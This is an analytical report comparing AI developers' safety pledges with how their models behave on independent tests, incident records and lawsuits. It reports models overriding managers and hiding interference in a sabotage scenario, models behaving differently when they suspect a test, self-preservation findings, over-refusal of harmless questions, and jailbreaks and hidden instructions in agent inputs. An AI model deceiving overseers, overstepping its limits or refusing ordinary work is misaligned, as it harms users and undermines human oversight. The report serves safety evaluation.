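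A second possibility is that the early promises were unworkable. Anthropic had committed itself to safeguards that it had never clearly defined. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says that the highest security level on RAND's scale is not currently possible. That is a good reason to change a promise to reach that level, but not a sufficient reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company can always stop training a model. Pausing seemed unworkable mainly because others would continue, so this explanation also depends on competition.

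New laws may have made companies more cautious about what they put in writing, since California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. The timing fits Anthropic, which published version 3.0 less than two months after California's law took effect. But Anthropic has a separate document for meeting its legal duties, so it had less need to weaken this one. The law also can't easily explain the clauses that Google DeepMind and OpenAI added in early 2025, months before the governor signed it.

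The hardest explanation to rule out is that a company would lose income by postponing a product even if it had no competitors. Customers can also push for weaker safeguards. Zarkesh gives the example of "zero data retention", an option that lets business customers have Anthropic keep no record of their requests. Ending it would have made misuse easier to detect, and Anthropic decided to do so but then reversed the decision. Zarkesh blames competitive pressure, but some customers would have wanted their data deleted even if Claude had been the only model on sale.

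The companies' wording suggests that competition is the reason for their exceptions, which apply when rivals are careless, not whenever safeguards cost too much. They might have chosen that wording because it sounds better than a wish for profit. But Anthropic also promised in version 3.0 to follow its stricter recommendations if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same, which would be an odd promise if it only wanted to avoid the expense.

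The legislation Amodei proposed in November would test that promise, because it would bind Anthropic's rivals too. A lab that weakened its pledge only because of competitors should support such a law and be willing to restore the pledge once the law takes effect.

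## Do developers that do more safety work release safer models?

The developers with the best-behaved models, Anthropic and OpenAI, also do a great deal of safety work. Among other developers, the link between safety work and model behaviour is much weaker. Google DeepMind has published more safety papers than OpenAI, yet on several tests its models behave more like xAI's than like OpenAI's. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published very little about the risks of their models, but their models behave fairly well.

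### What the Current Harms grades measure

The 2026 AI Safety Index bases its Current Harms grades on nine indicators. Four are sets of safety tests designed by outside researchers. Three cover whether customers can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, whether the company marks AI-generated content, and how it treats users' data. The last two cover serious incidents and military use.

The table shows these grades alongside those for Risk Assessment, the domain that best reflects how carefully a company tests its models. It also gives results from three of the four sets of tests. HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of harmful and biased answers. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, gives a model 5,694 requests that it should refuse and measures how often it does. The Center for AI Safety's average covers six tests, including one of whether a model lies under pressure, and a lower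 average is better.

| Developer | Current Harms | Risk Assessment | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Center for AI Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | C- | F | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| Meta | D- | D+ | none | none | none |
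| DeepSeek | D- | F | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| xAI | F | D- | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

(Google DeepMind's AIR-Bench average is probably too low, because all four of the scores that make it up are above 0.80.)

Converted to numbers, the two sets of letter grades have a correlation of about 0.6 across the nine companies, but about −0.3 without the three leading labs. Six companies are too few for the negative figure to mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that companies outside the top three that test more have safer products.

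Meta is the clearest mismatch in one direction. It tests its models more than Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud does, yet its grade here is a full letter lower. But the Future of Life Institute had no test results for Meta's Muse Spark model, so the reviewers had to rely on other evidence. The $375 million jury finding that one of them cited was about whether Meta had misled people over the safety of its platforms and endangered children. Meta had asked the court to keep AI chatbots out of that trial altogether. Its D- may therefore say more about its social networks than about its models. (New Mexico, which brought the case, also alleged that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use romantic AI companions against his staff's warnings. Meta says the state picked its documents selectively.)

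Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud show the opposite mismatch, scoring better in this domain than their safety work would suggest. Chinese rules already require companies to train models to refuse many requests and to label AI-generated content, and both count towards the score. Z.ai's model may also refuse too much. It had the best AIR-Bench score but got only 0.46 on a HELM test that penalises refusals of harmless questions, where most of the others scored above 0.9.

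xAI's grade depends heavily on incidents. Its Grok 4.3 did about as well as Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro on both Stanford tests and better on the Center for AI Safety's. The difference was largest on hazardous questions about virology, where Grok failed to refuse 44%, compared with 42% for Claude Opus 4.7, 84% for GPT-5.5 and 99.5% for Gemini. (The Institute labels these as refusal rates but counts lower figures as better, so they must be rates of failing to refuse.) xAI uses filters for requests about biological weapons, which could explain this. A developer can get a good result on a narrow danger with one well-aimed filter and no research programme.

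### Nine developers, 904 scenarios

The broadest independent comparison is *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios in which behaving well has some downside. In one, a user with a flawed business plan mentions their experience at a start-up accelerator, and the model should maintain its criticism unless the user offers better evidence. Many scenarios span several messages, and the user applies more pressure if the model starts to give way.

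Claude Opus 4.5 marked the answers from 1 to 5, and a model passed with a 4 or a 5. An Anthropic judge could have favoured Anthropic's models, but when people marked 50 of the conversations, their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude's, and the researchers found negligible bias towards Claude models. However, people and the judge often gave different reasons for failing an answer.

These are the results for each developer's best model, beside the number of safety papers on the Institute's list. Z.ai was not in the comparison.

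| Developer | Best model | Scenarios passed | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 28 |
| Google | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 71% | 40 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 67% | 0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 67% | not in the Index |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 66% | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | 66% | 4 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 57% | 9 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.1 | 49% | 0 |

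The pattern is much like the one in the Index. Among the eight developers with a figure for papers, the correlation between papers and pass rates is about 0.8, but among the five outside the leading labs it is roughly zero. Google's pass rate is only four points above xAI's and 16 below OpenAI's. Meta's result is out of date because Meta released Llama 4 before the change of leadership that improved its safety work.

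Google's position shows that a developer can do a lot of safety research without releasing safer models. Much of the research on the list is about future systems, so there is no reason to expect it to make this year's chatbots better at resisting pressure from users.

OpenAI also did worse in a test of consumer apps. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with CNN in late 2025, using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. The 18 scenarios included school shootings and political assassinations, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused to help most of the time; ChatGPT and Gemini were among the eight that did not. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses, while Claude actively discouraged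 the user in 76%. Some of the help may have been information that anyone could look up, but a company that tells users to expect age-appropriate answers should still want its chatbot to notice a child planning a shooting.

### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common technique for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read for a task. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American models.

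The evaluation had a political purpose, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation. President Trump's AI plan had asked for it, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it showed "American AI dominates". Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the research group FAR.AI, provide some confirmation in *Security Stress Test*. They tested the later DeepSeek V4 Pro on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism and got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, so DeepSeek's weak record on safety work does show in its products.

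Z.ai's record is more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers tried to get round its safeguards. It probably also resisted hidden instructions better than other open-weight models. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working software attack with no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

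Z.ai had published no results of its own on any of these safeguards. It may have tested them privately, or the safeguards may be a by-product of training the model to satisfy Chinese regulators. Z.ai's F for Risk Assessment made the model look less safe than it was.

The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from working on software attacks either. In July 2026, a joint team from the British and American governments reported that the model attempted to develop attacks and carry out offensive operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack.

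The comparisons between countries tested models under somewhat different conditions. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights, but it tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on. GLM-5.2 might have done better on Z.ai's own service. The test still fairly measures what a criminal could get from each company, because a criminal can also download GLM-5.2.

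### Audits of misaligned behaviour

Refusal tests show only how a model responds to bad users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares models on that and on whether they misbehave on their own. In Petri, one AI plays the users and surroundings of the model being tested, and other AIs judge the transcript. Anthropic ran each model through 181 scenarios twice, with a different AI playing the users and surroundings each time. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored each model's 362 transcripts.

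Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best, rarely deceiving users or helping with misuse. Grok 4 was the most likely to do something nobody had asked for and then deceive users about it when questioned. In Anthropic's first comparison, three months earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for deceiving users.

Anthropic ranked its own model joint best, which is awkward, although two of the three judges came from rivals and one of those rivals made the other top-ranked model. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will accept the results as neutral.

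A later audit produced a more worrying result for Google. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, 20 times each, in a fictional AI company where the model works as a research agent. The model has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, its managers have overruled it, and the experiment is about to start. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one run, and the other ten models never hid any.

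Many of those ten models still overrode their managers but told them they had done so. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs, Grok 4.3 in three and Claude Opus 4.7 in two. On this measure, an xAI model did better than several Anthropic models.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates, because they developed the scenario mainly by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another version, a different model might have hidden something. The sample is also small: a model that never hid anything in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time, at 95% confidence. But the gap between 11 and zero is too large to be due to chance, and Google has published as much safety research as almost any other developer.

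### Harm outside the tests

xAI had the worst documented failure of a safeguard. In January 2026, its Grok image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on X over one 24-hour period, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the Future of Life Institute. Researchers estimated that it made about three million such images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. xAI first blamed users. Eleven days later, it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from undressing real people in pictures, but investigators found that the separate Grok app still did so.

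This failure is strong evidence of weak safety practice. Sexual images of children are among the most obvious things for an image generator to refuse, and any competent test would have checked for them. xAI had said in a system card two months earlier that it filtered such requests. Its slow and partial fix is equally strong evidence, and most or all of its safety team had left by February.

The lawsuits over suicides are harder to interpret, and most involve the leading labs. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death and that OpenAI deliberately removed safety rules in the months before it. Joel Gavalas says Google's Gemini drove his 36-year-old son to suicide by simulating a romantic relationship. Google replies that Gemini told the son it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. Google also settled a case over the death of a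 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google employees. Google says Character.AI designed and ran its own models.

These are allegations, and a settlement does not establish who was at fault. If the Raine family is right about the removed rules, the case is evidence about OpenAI's priorities as well as about one conversation. OpenAI has told the Institute that it has tested models for mental-health risks before release since GPT-5.3.

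Another case shows that having safety staff is not enough if the people with the authority to act on their warnings do too little. Before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. The company only banned the account, and the attacker opened another. Sam Altman later apologised and promised to strengthen the rules for contacting police.

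Anthropic has fewer known cases of this kind, but it has some of other kinds. In 2025 it disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. The Washington Post has suggested that Claude may have played a part in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military's investigation was still open when the Institute compiled its evidence.

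### Users, ability and open weights

Lawsuit counts are misleading unless they are adjusted for the number of users. Suppose two equally safe chatbots each contribute to one death a year for every 20 million users. A company with 800 million users would then face 40 cases a year, while one with five million would most likely face none. OpenAI would attract more lawsuits than Mistral even if ChatGPT were much safer. User numbers do not excuse Grok's record, because Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

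A developer's safety record also depends on who uses its models. People tell consumer chatbots about their loneliness and their marriages, but seldom tell a coding agent at work. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so its cleaner record on suicides may be partly due to who its customers are. The violence test is useful here because it tested every chatbot with the same teenage user.

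More capable models also tend to behave better. Petrova and Burden compared 19 models' overall behaviour with their scores on an index of general ability and found a correlation of 0.72. Ability accounts for about half of the variation, so Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have some of their lead even without any extra safety work. Ability can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's largest model passed fewer scenarios than its small one (43% against 45%).

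Ability also changes how much harm a failure can do. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in 10% of attempts, and the strongest model in 70%. If Kimi never refuses, a stronger model that refuses six times out of seven is about equally dangerous to that network, since

0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1.

A leading lab therefore needs much better safeguards than Moonshot just to offer a product that is no more dangerous.

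Open-weight models did worse than closed ones in Petrova and Burden's comparison, averaging 3.41 out of 5 against 4.05. Petrova and Burden suggest that the large closed labs invest more in safety training and that open developers may face pressure to restrict their models less. Open-weight models can still score well, as OpenAI's gpt-oss came seventh of the 24, ahead of every model from xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies. However, others can retrain a model once its weights are published, and none of these scores accounts for that.

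### Models that notice the test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. This makes Anthropic's lead harder to interpret, since recent Claude models write that they suspect a test much more often than Gemini 3 Pro does. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios to be more realistic and added a program that rejects implausible messages, which together cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by about 47%. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down.

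For most models, misbehaviour stayed roughly the same when the scenarios became more realistic. That is mildly reassuring, because a model that behaved well only because it was suspicious should have behaved worse once it was less so. Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed suspicion in 12 of the 20 runs of the sabotage scenario and secretly interfered in seven of those 12, compared with four of the other eight. It might have treated the scenario as a game, in which case the result exaggerates how badly it would behave in a real company.

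### Why good behaviour today proves little about stronger models

A test can only find misbehaviour that the model can carry out. If a model cannot copy itself to another computer, its failure to do so doesn't show whether it would if it could. A more capable successor may also be better at recognising tests, which would make its results harder to trust when they matter more.

General good behaviour may not predict the traits that matter most for loss of control. Petrova and Burden found that nearly all of their 37 kinds of behaviour rose and fell together, so a model that resisted flattery was also likely to protect private data. Self-preservation, one of the behaviours that worry researchers most, was the exception. Its link with the overall pattern was close to zero (−0.11), so a high overall score barely helps predict whether a model would accept being shut down. The study covered only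 24 models, so this result could change.

Rare failures are a further difficulty. If a model behaved perfectly in all 904 scenarios, the usual rule of thumb would put the highest plausible failure rate at

3/904 ≈ 0.33%.

An agent that did a million tasks could then fail more than 3,000 times. That many rude answers would be tolerable, but one successful escape might cause a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that real tasks resemble the tests, which becomes less likely as companies give their models more freedom.

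Anthropic and OpenAI did best in most of these comparisons of released models, but they were also the two companies whose models broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, during tests without the usual safeguards or monitoring. Customers who chat with Claude or ChatGPT see how a model behaves with its protections in place, while the most serious risks may come from a stronger model inside the company that doesn't have them yet.
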